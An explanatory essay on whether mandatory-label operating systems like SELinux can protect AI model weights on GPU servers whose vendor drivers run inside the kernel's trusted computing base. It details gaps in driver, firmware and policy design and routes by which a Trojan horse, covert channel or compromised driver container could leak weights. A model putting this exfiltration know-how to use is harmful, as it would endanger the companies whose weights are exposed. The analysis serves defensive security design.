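# Vendor GPU kernel drivers inside the trusted computing base of labeled operating systems

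## What does a labeled operating system promise?

A labeled operating system attaches a sensitivity label to every process and file. Its kernel, the part of the system that runs with full control of the machine, refuses any access that would let information flow from a higher label to a lower one. The US military sponsored the early designs in the 1970s because it wanted to run classified and unclassified work on the same computers. The idea has a newer use at companies that train large AI models. Their most valuable files are model weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. The weights are used on servers full of GPUs (graphics processors, which do the arithmetic of training). To use a GPU, the server loads the vendor's driver, about a million lines of code, into the same kernel that enforces the labels. Whether the labels still protect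 anything on such a machine depends on what the system was meant to guarantee and what its designers assumed about devices.

File permissions on an ordinary computer are discretionary, meaning that the owner of a file decides who may read it, and any program the owner runs can change that decision. The owner cannot change a mandatory label. Multilevel security (MLS) means running work at several sensitivity levels on one system under such labels. According to Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, the restrictions must hold whatever users or administrators do.

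Cruder measures can give the same protection as labels. *A Framework for Evaluating Computer Architectures to Support Systems with Security Requirements* (Landwehr, Tretick and colleagues, 1987) lists them: take the secret data off the machine, keep uncleared people away from the terminals, or clear every user to the highest level. These measures work on any hardware, but they place the burden on the people around the computer. Labels are worth using only where an organization wants people or programs of unequal trust on one machine. An AI company that kept its weights on a separate cluster and admitted only a few vetted staff would need labels much less.

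### Levels, categories and two inequalities

A label has two parts. The level is a rank, say 0 for public material up to 3 for the most sensitive. The categories are a set of tags with no order among them, which usually stand for projects. The Department of Defense (1985), in the evaluation criteria that people call the Orange Book after the color of its cover, recommended room for at least sixteen levels and sixty-four categories. Write a label as a pair L = (ℓ, C), with ℓ the level and C the set of categories. Then

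L₁ ≥ L₂ (L₁ "dominates" L₂) exactly when ℓ₁ ≥ ℓ₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂.

Some labels cannot be compared. For example, neither (2, {pretraining}) nor (2, {evaluation}) dominates the other, so no information may flow between them.

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, working at the MITRE Corporation in the 1970s, built a formal model of military secrecy on this relation. For a subject S (in practice a process acting for some user) and an object O (a file, a stretch of memory, a device), it has two main rules:

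- S may read O only if L(S) ≥ L(O). This is "no read up".
- S may write O only if L(O) ≥ L(S). This is "no write down".

A process that wants to both read and write an object therefore needs exactly the object's label.

Suppose a company labels its weights file (3, {weights}) and a researcher's shell (2, {weights}). The researcher belongs to the project, so the shell has the category, but the kernel refuses the read because 2 is less than 3. A shell at (3, ∅) would also fail because it lacks the category. A training job at (3, {weights}) can read the file and save new checkpoints under the same label. It cannot write to the researcher's home directory or to a network connection labeled at level 2.

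The write rule matters because a training job uses many libraries, and one of them could contain a Trojan horse, code that does its advertised work and also steals data. This code would run with the job's label, so it could read the weights, but the write rule would stop it from copying them anywhere with a lower label. The Department of Defense cited a formal result showing that the write rule is enough to keep Trojan horses from compromising information. Labels are appealing for weights mainly because this protection does not depend on trusting the training code.

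The researcher still needs the loss curves, though, so some data must eventually move to a lower secrecy level. Bell and LaPadula allowed for trusted subjects, which are processes exempt from the write rule, and somebody has to vouch for each one. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, describes a system built at Digital Equipment Corporation in which a user who lowered the secrecy of a file normally had to look through all of it first. The kernel rejected any file with invisible characters, even a space at the end of a line, because a Trojan horse could hide data there. That process would work for a page of loss values, but nobody can inspect a terabyte of weights by eye.

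Bell and LaPadula also proved that if the system starts in a secure state and every step obeys their rules, then every later state is secure. The proof is by induction over steps, so it covers only the accesses that appear in the model. If a device writes to memory without a request that the kernel has checked, the theorem remains true but does not cover that write, so it no longer guarantees that the system is secure.

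### The reference monitor

The two inequalities specify what the kernel should refuse. Whether a real kernel refuses it is an engineering question, and the usual standard comes from a panel that studied the problem for the US Air Force. Anderson (1972) wrote up the panel's conclusions in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*.

The panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account who programs the machine and looks for flaws. Operating systems of the day ran largely in a privileged state in which the hardware did not limit what memory they could access, and Anderson thought it "virtually impossible" to validate their 100,000 or more instructions. A failed break-in proved little, because an undiscovered route might remain and the vendor's next update could well open a new one. The main points of attack included the input/output interface, the part of the system that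 deals with devices.

The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes, to data, to other programs or to peripherals, against what its user may do. It has to meet three demands:

1. It must always be invoked. This includes references that the operating system itself makes on a user's behalf.
2. It must be tamperproof. If a program can alter the monitor, its verdicts are worthless.
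3. It must be small enough to verify. Anderson equated this with being capable of a proof of correctness.

The demands are less independent than they appear in the list. If the monitor shares its privileged memory with a large body of other code, it is tamperproof only if none of that code corrupts it, so verification has to cover all of it. Landwehr and colleagues made the same point about two Navy computers whose design encouraged programmers to run large parts of the system in privileged mode. Code running in that mode can violate the policy it is there to enforce.

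The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure could break the security policy. A routine that never reads a label still belongs to the TCB if a bug in it could overwrite one. The Department of Defense wanted designers to draw the boundary so that nothing outside it had to be trusted, and warned that confidence is harder to establish as the code inside grows. The term was partly a concession to commercial vendors. The Department wanted them to take part, but many of their systems had no small kernel, so "TCB" covers whatever does the checking, up to the entire system, even where the third demand is only partly met.

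### What the Orange Book asked of devices

The Orange Book ranks systems from class D (evaluated and failed) up through C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. Each class adds requirements to the one below. Mandatory labels start at B1, while the clauses relevant to a device such as a GPU start at several different classes.

| Clause | First class | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Object reuse | C2 | Before storage passes to a new subject, the system revokes all earlier rights to it. Nothing that the previous subject produced may remain available, even in encrypted form. |
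| Labels and the two inequalities | B1 | These apply to the processes, files, memory segments and devices under the TCB's control. Each input/output device counts as either single-level or multilevel. |
| Device labels | B2 | Every attached physical device can carry a minimum and a maximum level. |
| Covert storage channels | B2 | The developer searches for them and measures or estimates the bandwidth of each. |
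| Separation of protection-critical code | B2 | The TCB uses the available hardware to keep the code that protection depends on apart from the rest. |
| All covert channels | B3 | The search extends to timing channels. |
| Minimizing the TCB | B3 | Designers work to reduce its complexity and leave out modules that protection does not need. |

The step from B1 to B2 matters more for devices than the table shows. At B1, the TCB may control only "a defined subset" of what is on the machine, and the developer picks the subset. At B2, the rules cover every resource that an outside program can reach "directly or indirectly", including memory on a GPU card, which programs reach through a driver. A B1 system could leave that memory unlabeled because the developer had not listed it as an object.

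The distinction between single-level and multilevel devices also matters because only a multilevel device must be trusted to keep levels apart. It handles data of several levels at once, whereas a single-level device handles one level at a time. A GPU that runs jobs with different labels side by side is a multilevel device in practice, regardless of its official designation.

A covert channel is a path by which a process passes information in violation of the policy. In a storage channel, one process changes something that another can observe, such as the amount of free space on a shared disk. In a timing channel, one process makes the other's response times vary. The Department of Defense classed covert channels above 100 bits per second as high-bandwidth, because many terminals ran at about that speed, and accepted channels below one bit per second in most settings. At 100 bits per second,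 a terabyte of model weights would take some 2,500 years to leak. But a thief who already holds an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key, and a 256-bit key would leak through a one-bit-per-second channel in a little over four minutes.

In 1985, evaluators had to analyze the TCB's source code and object code as well as its design documents for any system rated B1 or higher. For division A, the test team also needed at least one member with proven skill in system programming on the machine in question, at a level of difficulty "equivalent to adding a device driver", so a competent tester could be expected to write a driver.

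The Department of Defense canceled the Orange Book in October 2002, and an international standard, the Common Criteria, replaced it, according to Wikipedia's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*. The Orange Book is still a useful yardstick because its clauses are specific enough for a system to fail them.

### Devices in two early high-assurance systems

A fast device uses direct memory access (DMA) to read or write host memory without the processor's involvement, so a software reference monitor cannot intercept these transfers. It can check the request that starts a transfer, or it can rely on hardware to check transfers as they happen.

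Honeywell relied on hardware in its Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP), which grew out of a military project of the 1970s. It added a Security Protection Module between the devices and memory of one of its minicomputers. The kernel filled in descriptors, table entries that state which stretch of memory or which device a process may use and how, and the module enforced them on device transfers as well as on the processor's own references. Drivers could therefore run outside the kernel, because a faulty driver could garble its own device's data but could not direct the device to memory that its process had no right to use. Landwehr and colleagues noted that parts of SCOMP's formal specification corresponded to functions that the hardware carried out. Present-day servers have a comparable part, the IOMMU, which limits a device's DMA to the host memory pages that the kernel has mapped for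 it.

Digital's VAX security kernel, which aimed at class A1, relied on software and on having few devices. It was a virtual machine monitor: it split one VAX computer into several virtual ones, gave each a label, and let ordinary operating systems run inside them. Karger and colleagues counted 48,785 executable statements in the whole kernel. The layer that held the device drivers came to 4,725 of them. Another 3,382 sat in the kernel's bottom layer, which contained the interrupt handlers for the device controllers and some processor-specific code. Devices thus took up at most a sixth of the kernel. (The count leaves out comments, declarations and blank lines, so any comparison with modern line counts is rough.)

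The team kept the kernel that small by leaving things out. Its drivers supported only directly connected terminals and storage devices, not high-speed networking, and it did not page memory to disk. The programmers also left out the standard runtime libraries of the programming languages they used, because somebody would have had to evaluate that code too.

Disk drives, tape drives, printers and terminal lines were labeled objects, and a virtual machine never drove one directly. An untrusted driver inside the virtual machine put its parameters in an agreed place and executed one special instruction, which trapped into the kernel. The kernel's own driver then did the transfer. Writing the untrusted drivers took a few engineer-years, about what a new VAX model would have required anyway.

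Inside the kernel, however, the drivers were unrestricted. The entire TCB ran in the processor's most privileged mode, with no hardware separation between its layers, so a bad driver could have defeated all of the system's protections. In this respect, the VAX kernel was no stricter than Linux is. But the team controlled the code and reviewed the design and text of every change, down to the smallest bug fix, and the drivers were short enough for this review to be effective. The resulting system was slower, delivering between 30 and 90 percent of the capacity of Digital's ordinary operating system, depending on the workload. It never became a product. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) examines the project and the reasons for its cancellation.

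### SELinux and the loaded module

Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), which the US National Security Agency first released in 2000, brought labels to mainstream computing by adding mandatory policy to the existing Linux kernel. The kernel calls a hook before operations such as opening a file, mapping memory or sending a signal. At each hook, SELinux looks up the labels of the process and the object, then allows or denies the operation according to a policy that the administrator has loaded. Most installations use only rules about types of program and types of file. An optional multilevel policy adds a level such as s3 and categories such as c7 to every label, and the kernel then applies the dominance relation. For ordinary files, the usual version of this policy lets a process write only at its own level. This is stricter than Bell and LaPadula's rule and prevents a low process from overwriting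 a high file that it cannot read. The VAX kernel generally applied the same restriction.

SELinux's rules are those of a real labeled system, but it is weaker as a reference monitor, for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its own code. Its hooks work only on the code paths where someone placed them. The whole kernel has tens of millions of lines of source code, most of it drivers. Any one machine runs only a fraction of that, but the fraction is still far larger than anything the VAX team would have called small. The Department of Defense had described this situation in general terms. When designers add security to an existing system, the TCB spreads over much of it, and trust can rest only on test results, which can't be exhaustive for something so complex. Such systems belonged in the lower classes. By that reasoning, Linux with SELinux can offer the features of B1 but falls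 far short of the assurance of B3.

Linux drivers are usually kernel modules, which are code that the system loads into the running kernel with the kernel's full privileges. Linux can require a valid cryptographic signature before it loads a module, and SELinux can restrict which processes may load one. Both checks happen only once, when the module is loaded. Afterwards the module shares the kernel's memory, and it can call internal functions that bypass the security hooks, rewrite the label of a process, or turn enforcement off altogether. Even if the module's author intends none of this, a bug that lets an ordinary program write to a kernel address of its choosing has the same effect.

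Programs talk to a driver through a device node, a file such as /dev/nvidia0 that stands for the device. SELinux can label the node and control which processes can open it. Programs then send most of their requests through ioctl, the system call for device-specific commands. Each call carries a command number and usually a pointer to data, and only the driver interprets them. SELinux can allow or refuse the call, and can filter by command number, but the driver determines what the command does and whose memory it affects.

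A patient reviewer could have read all the code behind such a call in the VAX kernel's drivers. A GPU driver of about a million lines is roughly two hundred times as long.

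## What does a GPU driver add to the kernel?

NVIDIA supplies most of the GPUs that companies use to train AI models. Its Linux driver runs partly in the kernel, partly inside every program that uses the GPU, and partly as firmware on the GPU itself. Only the kernel part can rewrite a label directly, but the trusted computing base must also include the firmware because it helps manage the memory where different jobs keep their data.

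### The kernel modules and their device nodes

The kernel part consists of five modules, which NVIDIA's *Kernel Modules* lists and which do quite different jobs.

| Module | What it does | Need on a training node |
|---|---|---|
| nvidia.ko | Gives every other part of the driver low-level access to the GPU | Always |
| nvidia-uvm.ko | Tracks each program's GPU address ranges and moves shared memory between processor and GPU | Always, for CUDA programs |
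| nvidia-peermem.ko | Lets network cards read and write GPU memory directly | Common on clusters |
| nvidia-modeset.ko | Programs the GPU's display engine | Usually none |
| nvidia-drm.ko | Connects the driver to Linux's own graphics subsystem | Usually none |

A training server has no monitor, so the two display modules have little to do there, and an administrator can usually keep them from loading. CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computation on its GPUs, requires the first two modules. NVIDIA publishes the source code of one version of the modules and supports GPUs from the Blackwell generation on only with that version.

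Programs reach the modules through device nodes. gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), a design document for Google's container sandbox, lists the nodes that a CUDA program needs: /dev/nvidiactl for the driver as a whole, /dev/nvidia0, /dev/nvidia1 and so on for the individual GPUs, and /dev/nvidia-uvm. Most control requests are ioctls on these nodes. Data usually moves through memory that the driver has mapped into the program instead.

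The device nodes may not exist yet when a CUDA program starts, so NVIDIA installs a helper, nvidia-modprobe, that loads the kernel module and creates them. The helper runs with root privileges no matter who starts it. On a default installation, an ordinary user can therefore load a million-line module into the kernel by starting a CUDA program. An SELinux policy can forbid this, but then the administrator has to load the driver at boot.

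### The library inside each program

The largest part of CUDA's logic is in libcuda.so, a closed library that runs inside the user's program. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) traces how the library submits work to the GPU. The library writes commands into a buffer and adds an eight-byte entry, containing the buffer's address and length, to a circular queue. It then writes the queue's number to a "doorbell", a GPU register that the driver has mapped into the program's address space. The GPU fetches the entry and executes the commands.

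The kernel handles the program's earlier requests for a queue and a mapping of the doorbell, but it takes no part in any of this. To see the commands, Yan and colleagues had to modify the kernel module to set a hardware watchpoint, a processor debugging feature, on the doorbell's address.

The closed library is outside the trusted computing base despite having this much freedom, because it runs with the job's label and a malicious job could replace it with its own code anyway. The policy therefore has to hold no matter what commands the library sends, so it depends on which memory those commands can reach.

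### The processor on the GPU

Since the Turing generation of 2018, NVIDIA's GPUs have contained a small processor, the GPU System Processor (GSP), that takes over GPU initialization and management from the host. The driver uses the GSP by default on every GPU that has one, according to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*. The main body of the driver, the resource manager, is therefore split between the host CPU and the GSP. NVIDIA calls the two parts CPU-RM and GSP-RM in a description quoted in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*.

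The kernel module on the host and the firmware on the GSP exchange messages through two queues. The host puts a request in the command queue, and the GSP writes the result to the status queue. *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, describes the message format because Nouveau, the community-written driver for NVIDIA cards, can use the same firmware. Two request types, rm_alloc and rm_control, correspond to ioctls that programs use to create driver objects and send them commands. A program's request can thus pass through the kernel module to the firmware.

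The firmware is large. The technical site threedots.ovh measured the 515 driver series of 2022, the first with published source. The main module's compiled core was 44 MB in the proprietary version and 6.3 MB in the open one, which works only with the GSP. The firmware file was 39 MB. These figures overstate how much code moved, because the proprietary core also carries firmware for other small processors on the GPU, and most of the GSP's file is data. Still, the file's section listing shows about 9.7 MB of machine code for the resource manager, more than the entire compiled core that stayed in the kernel.

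*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) found that on the Hopper generation, another processor on the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware before starting it. The signature proves that the firmware came from NVIDIA, but its source code is closed, so an outside evaluator cannot review it as the Orange Book required.

Moving code to the GSP reduces the code that runs in kernel memory, and a stray pointer in the firmware cannot directly overwrite a label there. But the GSP controls the GPU and communicates with the host by DMA. Even with an IOMMU, faulty firmware could mix up two jobs' data on the GPU, so the firmware belongs to the trusted computing base on any node where jobs with different labels share a GPU.

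### One allocation, from program to page table

The usual way for a CUDA program to get GPU memory is to call a function named cudaMalloc. The call both reserves physical memory and gives the program an address for it. On a current driver, the steps are roughly these:

1. The library looks for space in memory that it already holds. The first cudaMalloc creates a large pool, and later calls may not need a new mapping from the kernel, as *CRAC* (2020), a paper on saving and restoring CUDA programs, observed.
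2. If the pool is too small, the library sends an ioctl to nvidia.ko. The top-level function there handles a few commands itself and passes most of them to the resource manager.
3. The resource manager reserves physical memory on the GPU, creates an object that represents it, and associates the object with a number, its handle.
4. The library sends two ioctls to nvidia-uvm.ko. One sets aside a range of GPU addresses, and the other asks the module to map the memory behind the handle into that range.
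5. nvidia-uvm.ko calls nvidia.ko to find the object. A kernel trace published by the security company Quarkslab shows this call passing from one module to the other. The driver then fills in the GPU's page tables, which translate the program's addresses into physical ones.
6. When the job runs, the GPU's memory management unit looks up each address in these tables and rejects any that they do not cover.

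*Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (2026) calls the range in step 4 "external" because nvidia-uvm.ko does not handle page faults for it. A program can also ask for managed memory, which starts as addresses without physical pages. When the GPU first touches such an address, it raises a fault, and nvidia-uvm.ko finds a physical page, copies in any data the CPU holds, and lets the GPU continue. With managed memory, the kernel module therefore makes mapping decisions while the job runs.

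In both cases, the hardware enforces rules that the kernel driver sets. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the page tables in detail. Each process has its own set, stored in the GPU's memory. An entry holds a physical page number, a read-only flag and two bits that indicate whether the page is in GPU or host memory. A wrong entry could therefore give a job access to another job's weights, or lead to a transfer to host memory that only an IOMMU could still stop. cudaMalloc uses 2 MB pages, so a full 80 GB GPU needs about 40,000 correct entries.

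The entries for host memory have a legitimate use, because a program can give the driver a range of its own ordinary memory for the GPU to read and write. The driver gets the pages behind those addresses from Linux and pins them, so that Linux cannot move them or give them to another program. Linux looks up the addresses in the calling process, which should prevent a program from naming another process's pages. However, the pages stay pinned until the driver object is destroyed, and until then the GPU's access depends on the driver's bookkeeping.

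### Clients, handles and classes

A program could try to send another program's handle in step 3. Linux's file permissions and SELinux's labels don't prevent this, because they control who may open /dev/nvidiactl, and every CUDA user needs to open it. Instead, nvidia.ko controls access to each piece of GPU memory through an object system that NVIDIA built for the purpose.

A program starts by opening /dev/nvidiactl and creating a client, the root of the program's tree of objects. The objects below the client are a device, an address space, the queues for submitting work, and the blocks of memory. An object's class determines which parameters its creator must supply and which commands the object accepts. Programs refer to objects by handles, much as they refer to open files by file descriptors in Linux.

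By default, the driver doesn't let a program use objects through one opening of /dev/nvidiactl if they were created through another, according to gVisor's account of the source code. This check separates two users' jobs on the same GPU. It acts as a second reference monitor inside the kernel, controlling clients' access to driver objects rather than processes' access to files. It bases access on who created an object, not on sensitivity levels.

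The driver also has an ioctl that duplicates an object into another client, and a client can set a policy for who may share its objects. In a labeled system's terms, this is discretionary control. Programs have good reasons to use it, since the processes of one training job often pass GPU buffers to each other.

Even a simple GPU program uses many driver operations. gVisor's engineers found that a minimal CUDA workload needs fourteen kinds of ioctl on nvidia.ko, ten on nvidia-uvm.ko and thirteen object classes. One of the fourteen, NV_ESC_RM_CONTROL, has its own set of commands, and the workload used more than forty of them. The engineers also saw nine command numbers that they could not find in the published source. A filter that checks only the ioctl number cannot distinguish these commands, because the command number is in the data that the program passes.

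### How large is the driver?

Debian's page for *count-lines.mk* lists 1,149,014 lines of C in version 555.58.02 of NVIDIA's open kernel modules, excluding comments and blank lines. By the same count, the older version 535.261.03 had 1,033,792. Version 555.58.02 is the newest in Debian's *nvidia-open-gpu-kernel-modules* package, but NVIDIA's *Driver Installation Guide* has already reached branch 620, so a current release is probably larger.

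AMD's driver, which is part of the Linux kernel source, is much longer. Ferramentas Linux's *The Linux Kernel's Colossus* (2026) puts it at 6,048,151 lines, 5,202,309 of them code, in a preview of Linux 7.0.

| Software | Size | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers in the VAX security kernel | 4,725 | Executable statements |
| Whole VAX security kernel | 48,785 | Executable statements |
| NVIDIA open modules, 555.58.02 | 1,149,014 | Lines of C |
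| AMD driver, Linux 7.0-rc1 | 5,202,309 | Lines of code |
| Whole Linux kernel, 6.17.9 | 26,684,085 | Lines of C |

Ferramentas Linux attributes much of the length of AMD's driver to automatically generated files. Most of these are headers that list the names and addresses of hardware registers for successive chip generations. Each of these lines defines a constant and produces no machine code unless another line uses it, so the extra length does not mean that AMD's driver is four or five times as hard to check as NVIDIA's.

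NVIDIA's total is inflated too, though it's hard to say by how much. Its source includes register definitions and covers several generations of GPU, while a training node usually has one. The resource manager's class system also relies on generated C code. A reviewer could not simply subtract that code, because some of it runs and sets up the objects the access checks depend on. Debian's count does not separate generated lines from handwritten ones.

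Even if only a tenth of the lines in NVIDIA's driver mattered on a given node, about 115,000 would remain, more than twice the size of the whole VAX security kernel. That count excludes the firmware on the GSP.

### Direct paths to other devices

A large model does not fit on one GPU, and the GPUs that share the work have to exchange results at every step of training. A model with 70 billion weights produces 70 billion gradients, the values used to compute corrections to the weights. At two bytes each, they take up 140 GB. If this data went through host memory, the GPU would copy it there for the network card to read, and the receiving machine would do the reverse. The extra copies would use memory bandwidth and leave expensive GPUs waiting.

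GPUDirect is NVIDIA's name for a family of techniques that move data to and from GPU memory without copying it through host memory. GPUs in the same server can read and write each other's memory over a direct link. Between servers, the network card transfers the data using remote direct memory access (RDMA), which moves data between two machines' memory without involving either processor. GPUDirect Storage does the same for disks, so a node can load training data or save a checkpoint without copying the data through host memory.

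Each shortcut makes the GPU driver share decisions about memory with another driver. For the network, nvidia-peermem.ko gives the network card's driver the physical addresses of GPU pages, and the card then transfers data on its own. The two drivers are linked so closely that a build error can break the connection. NVIDIA's release notes *Version 535.216.03 (Linux)* warn that nvidia-peermem.ko fails to load on some non-Intel systems because the build picks up the wrong description of the network driver's functions. Newer systems can use DMABUF, Linux's general mechanism for sharing buffers between drivers, but both drivers still have to get the addresses and lifetimes right.

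Besides the NVIDIA modules, the trusted computing base of a training node includes the network card's driver and firmware, and often a storage module. Servers that connect their GPUs through switches also run Fabric Manager, a service that configures those switches. A fault in any of these could send model weights to the wrong place.

### How the driver reaches a node

On a single server, an administrator installs the driver as a package. A tool called DKMS often compiles the modules on the machine and recompiles them whenever the kernel changes. The modules, the GSP firmware and the user-space libraries must all come from the same release, since NVIDIA does not promise stable interfaces between them. An organization therefore cannot keep a reviewed version of the kernel modules while updating the libraries. According to gVisor, NVIDIA announces driver vulnerabilities in batches every three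 to four months, and a thorough review would have to keep up with the fixes.

Large clusters often run Kubernetes, which distributes programs over many machines in containers. A container packages a program with its files but shares the host's kernel, so it cannot have its own GPU driver. NVIDIA's GPU Operator uses Kubernetes to install the driver, which would be tedious to do by hand on thousands of nodes. It can start a driver container on every GPU node. This container runs in privileged mode, which lifts most of the usual restrictions, and loads the driver's modules into the host's kernel.

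Ordinary jobs do not need these privileges. A device plugin reports to Kubernetes which nodes have free GPUs, and NVIDIA's container toolkit adds the GPU device files and matching libraries to the job's container. But anyone who can change the driver container's image, or the settings that select it, can run code in the kernel of every GPU node in the cluster. The registry that stores the image and the accounts that administer Kubernetes are therefore as sensitive as root access on the nodes.

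Requiring signed modules gives limited protection on a node that compiles its own. The signing key usually needs to be on that node, where an attacker with root access can use it to sign their own module. Some distributions avoid this by compiling and signing the modules centrally, so the key never leaves the distributor.

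## What do the labels see of work on a GPU?

SELinux can label a GPU's device nodes, but it has no labels for the memory on the card or for the objects that the driver keeps. It can therefore control which programs may use a GPU, but the vendor's driver then controls what each program can reach, without using the labels. As a result, SELinux does not meet the first requirement of a reference monitor on a GPU, which is to check every access, even when all the software works as intended.

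### The checks at the device node

SELinux checks access when a CUDA program opens a device node such as /dev/nvidia0, maps driver memory through the node, or sends it an ioctl.

Opening a device file requires the `open` permission, plus `read`, `write` or both, depending on the access requested. CUDA opens device files for both reading and writing. Mapping a device file requires the `map` permission. SELinux also checks `read` again, and `write` if the mapping is shared and writable, as it is for the doorbell used to submit work. An ioctl requires the `ioctl` permission, which a policy can limit to particular command numbers.

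SELinux allows an access only if both its type rules and its level rules, which apply the two inequalities, allow it. In the reference policy, the rule collection from which most Linux distributions derive their own, the level rules for device nodes cover reading and writing but not ioctl or map. A comment in the policy file lists ioctl among the permissions with no multilevel restriction. For map, the read and write checks that go with a mapping still apply.

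### A job at s3 and a node at s0

*Policy prevents kwin_wayland from accessing /dev/nvidia-modeset* (Gunnerson, 2024) lists the NVIDIA device nodes on a Fedora 41 machine. All were at level s0, and their ordinary file permissions let any user read and write them.

Suppose a server with a multilevel policy keeps this label, which puts the GPU's device node at s0, and a training job starts at s3. The job may read the node because s3 dominates s0, but it may not write to it because the reference policy allows writes only at the object's own level. CUDA opens the node for both reading and writing, so the open fails and the program finds no GPU. Under the unmodified policy, only jobs at s0, which have no secrets, can use the GPU.

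The refusal is correct under Bell and LaPadula's rules. Any process at s0 can read an s0 object, and an s3 job could leave data in the GPU's memory for such a process to read.

The policy reliably stops the ordinary CUDA library, but a hostile program at s3 might still be able to pass information to a program at s0. It could open the node read-only, which the level rules allow, and then send ioctls, which the rules don't cover. It could not map the doorbell for writing, so it could not submit work in the usual way. But unless the driver itself rejects ioctls on a read-only open, the program might still create driver objects or reserve memory, and a program at s0 might notice the effect.

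An administrator who wants the s3 job to run has to change something:

| Change | Why the write then passes | What the administrator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel the nodes to s3 before the job starts | The levels are equal | Jobs at other levels have to wait |
| Give the nodes a range from s0 to s3 and allow writes within it | The job's level lies inside the range | The driver must keep the levels apart |
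| Exempt the nodes from the level rules | SELinux no longer compares levels for them | The driver must keep all labels apart |
| Give the job a privilege to write at any level | SELinux no longer applies the write rule to the job | The job can copy weights into any file that the type rules let it write |

The privilege is the worst choice because it exempts the unexamined code from the write rule meant to confine it. A trusted helper that opens the node and passes the descriptor to the job would not avoid the problem, since SELinux checks the job's access again when the job receives the descriptor.

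Relabeling fits the Orange Book's idea of a single-level device, but all the GPUs in a server share /dev/nvidiactl and /dev/nvidia-uvm, so they would have to change level together. Relabeling also leaves existing mappings in place. A process from the previous job that still has a doorbell mapped could keep submitting work, so the administrator has to end every such process before relabeling.

Even if a container system creates a separate set of device nodes for each container, jobs at different levels still share the driver, and perhaps the GPU. The kernel finds the driver through a pair of numbers stored in the node (195 and 0 for the first GPU in Gunnerson's listing), and two nodes can hold the same pair but carry different labels. SELinux therefore allows each job to open the node at its own level, even though both nodes lead to the same driver.

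A range of levels is more accurate, because it declares the GPU a multilevel device. Older level rules, in a copy that CentOS keeps, let a process write to any device whose range included the process's level. The later rules require equal levels unless the device's type has an explicit exemption for writes within its range. A patch recorded by Fedora added that exemption in late 2006. Either way, the label on the node relies on driver behavior that SELinux cannot check.

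### What published policies do

The 2019 version of the reference policy applies the level rules strictly to GPUs. Debian's *devices.te* declares a type for each kind of device node and exempts the types for /dev/null and /dev/zero from the level rules, which is safe because nothing a program writes to either can be read back. Printers get the narrower exemption for writes within a range. The two types that cover GPUs, dri_device_t for Linux's own graphics subsystem and xserver_misc_device_t for NVIDIA's nodes, get neither exemption.

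The reference policy has had later releases, including one from June 2026 that Gentoo packages, and distributions add their own changes. An exemption takes a single line next to the type's declaration, so an administrator should check the installed version for that line before relying on the 2019 defaults.

Android took the opposite course. It uses SELinux categories to separate apps and users, but its list of device types marks gpu_device as an "mlstrustedobject" because, according to a comment there, most apps with a user interface use it. Under Android's level rules, this mark waives the level comparison for reading and writing, but not for creating or relabeling a node. The mark was in Android's main branch in 2024, and in late 2025 it was still in the version of Android that Unplugged publishes for its phones.

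This is a reasonable tradeoff on a phone, where the categories mostly keep one app out of another's files and an app can usually leak its own data over the internet anyway. On a server that holds model weights, the same line would remove the most important part of the policy.

Few GPU servers have the s0/s3 problem, because few run a multilevel policy. Red Hat's default policy gives each container a pair of categories and requires the container's categories to include those of any object it accesses. A GPU device node at s0 has no categories, so every container passes this check. Because the policy has no write-down rule, a container can also write to other objects without categories if the type rules allow it.

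Type rules can still block a GPU. Dupont (2023), in *The container_use_devices boolean doesn't allow the map operation on NVIDIA GPU*, reported that even nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's status tool, crashed in containers on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.2. The administrator had turned on the setting that lets containers use devices, but it did not include the map permission on xserver_misc_device_t. Dupont worked around this with a single rule granting that permission, and Red Hat shipped a fix later that year.

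The rule covers every node of that type. An early comment in the policy that CentOS keeps describes xserver_misc_device_t as for nodes "such as the NVidia binary-only driver", and the name shows that the type was meant for display servers. When /dev/nvidia0 and /dev/nvidia1 have the same type and level, SELinux cannot give one job the first GPU and another job the second. Container systems do that with a different kernel feature, an allowlist of device numbers, which does not include sensitivity levels.

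Even these coarse labels depend on how each node was created. Gunnerson found /dev/nvidia-modeset with the generic type for device files, because SELinux had no rule assigning a type to a newly created node of that name. The desktop lost access to the node until Fedora added the rule. On a multilevel system, a node could also get the wrong level. A new object takes its creator's level by default, so if a job at s3 is the first to trigger NVIDIA's helper program, the helper could create a node at s3 that jobs at s0 cannot open.

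On Android, SELinux controls ioctls more precisely. Google's *Further Hardening Android GPUs* (2025) sorts the commands of Arm's Mali driver into those that ordinary apps need, those for profiling, and those that no app should use in production. SELinux allows the first group, restricts the second to developers' tools and debuggable apps, and blocks the third. Google first logged violations without blocking them, to avoid breaking apps. According to Android's *GPU syscall filtering*, the filter runs on Pixel 6 to Pixel 9 phones.

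This kind of filter prevents a hostile program from reaching flawed code, and it would be worth having on a training node. It is less effective for NVIDIA's driver because the ioctl number does not reveal which control command a program is sending. Filtering commands also would not control which job's memory a permitted command can touch.

### Two jobs with different categories

Suppose the administrator has exempted the nodes and two jobs share a GPU, one labeled (3, {A}) and the other (3, {B}). Neither label dominates the other, so no information may pass between the jobs. SELinux enforces this for their files, but on the GPU their separation depends on the driver, which checks that each program uses only its own objects and fills in the page tables.

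This protects job A's data from snooping by job B, but it does not stop job A from leaking the data, which the write rule was designed to prevent. A Trojan horse in job A could copy weights into a GPU buffer and set the buffer's sharing policy to admit other programs. Job B could then have the driver duplicate the buffer's object into job B's own client. If the driver's sharing rules allow this, for example because the same Linux user runs both jobs, SELinux treats the request as just another permitted ioctl.

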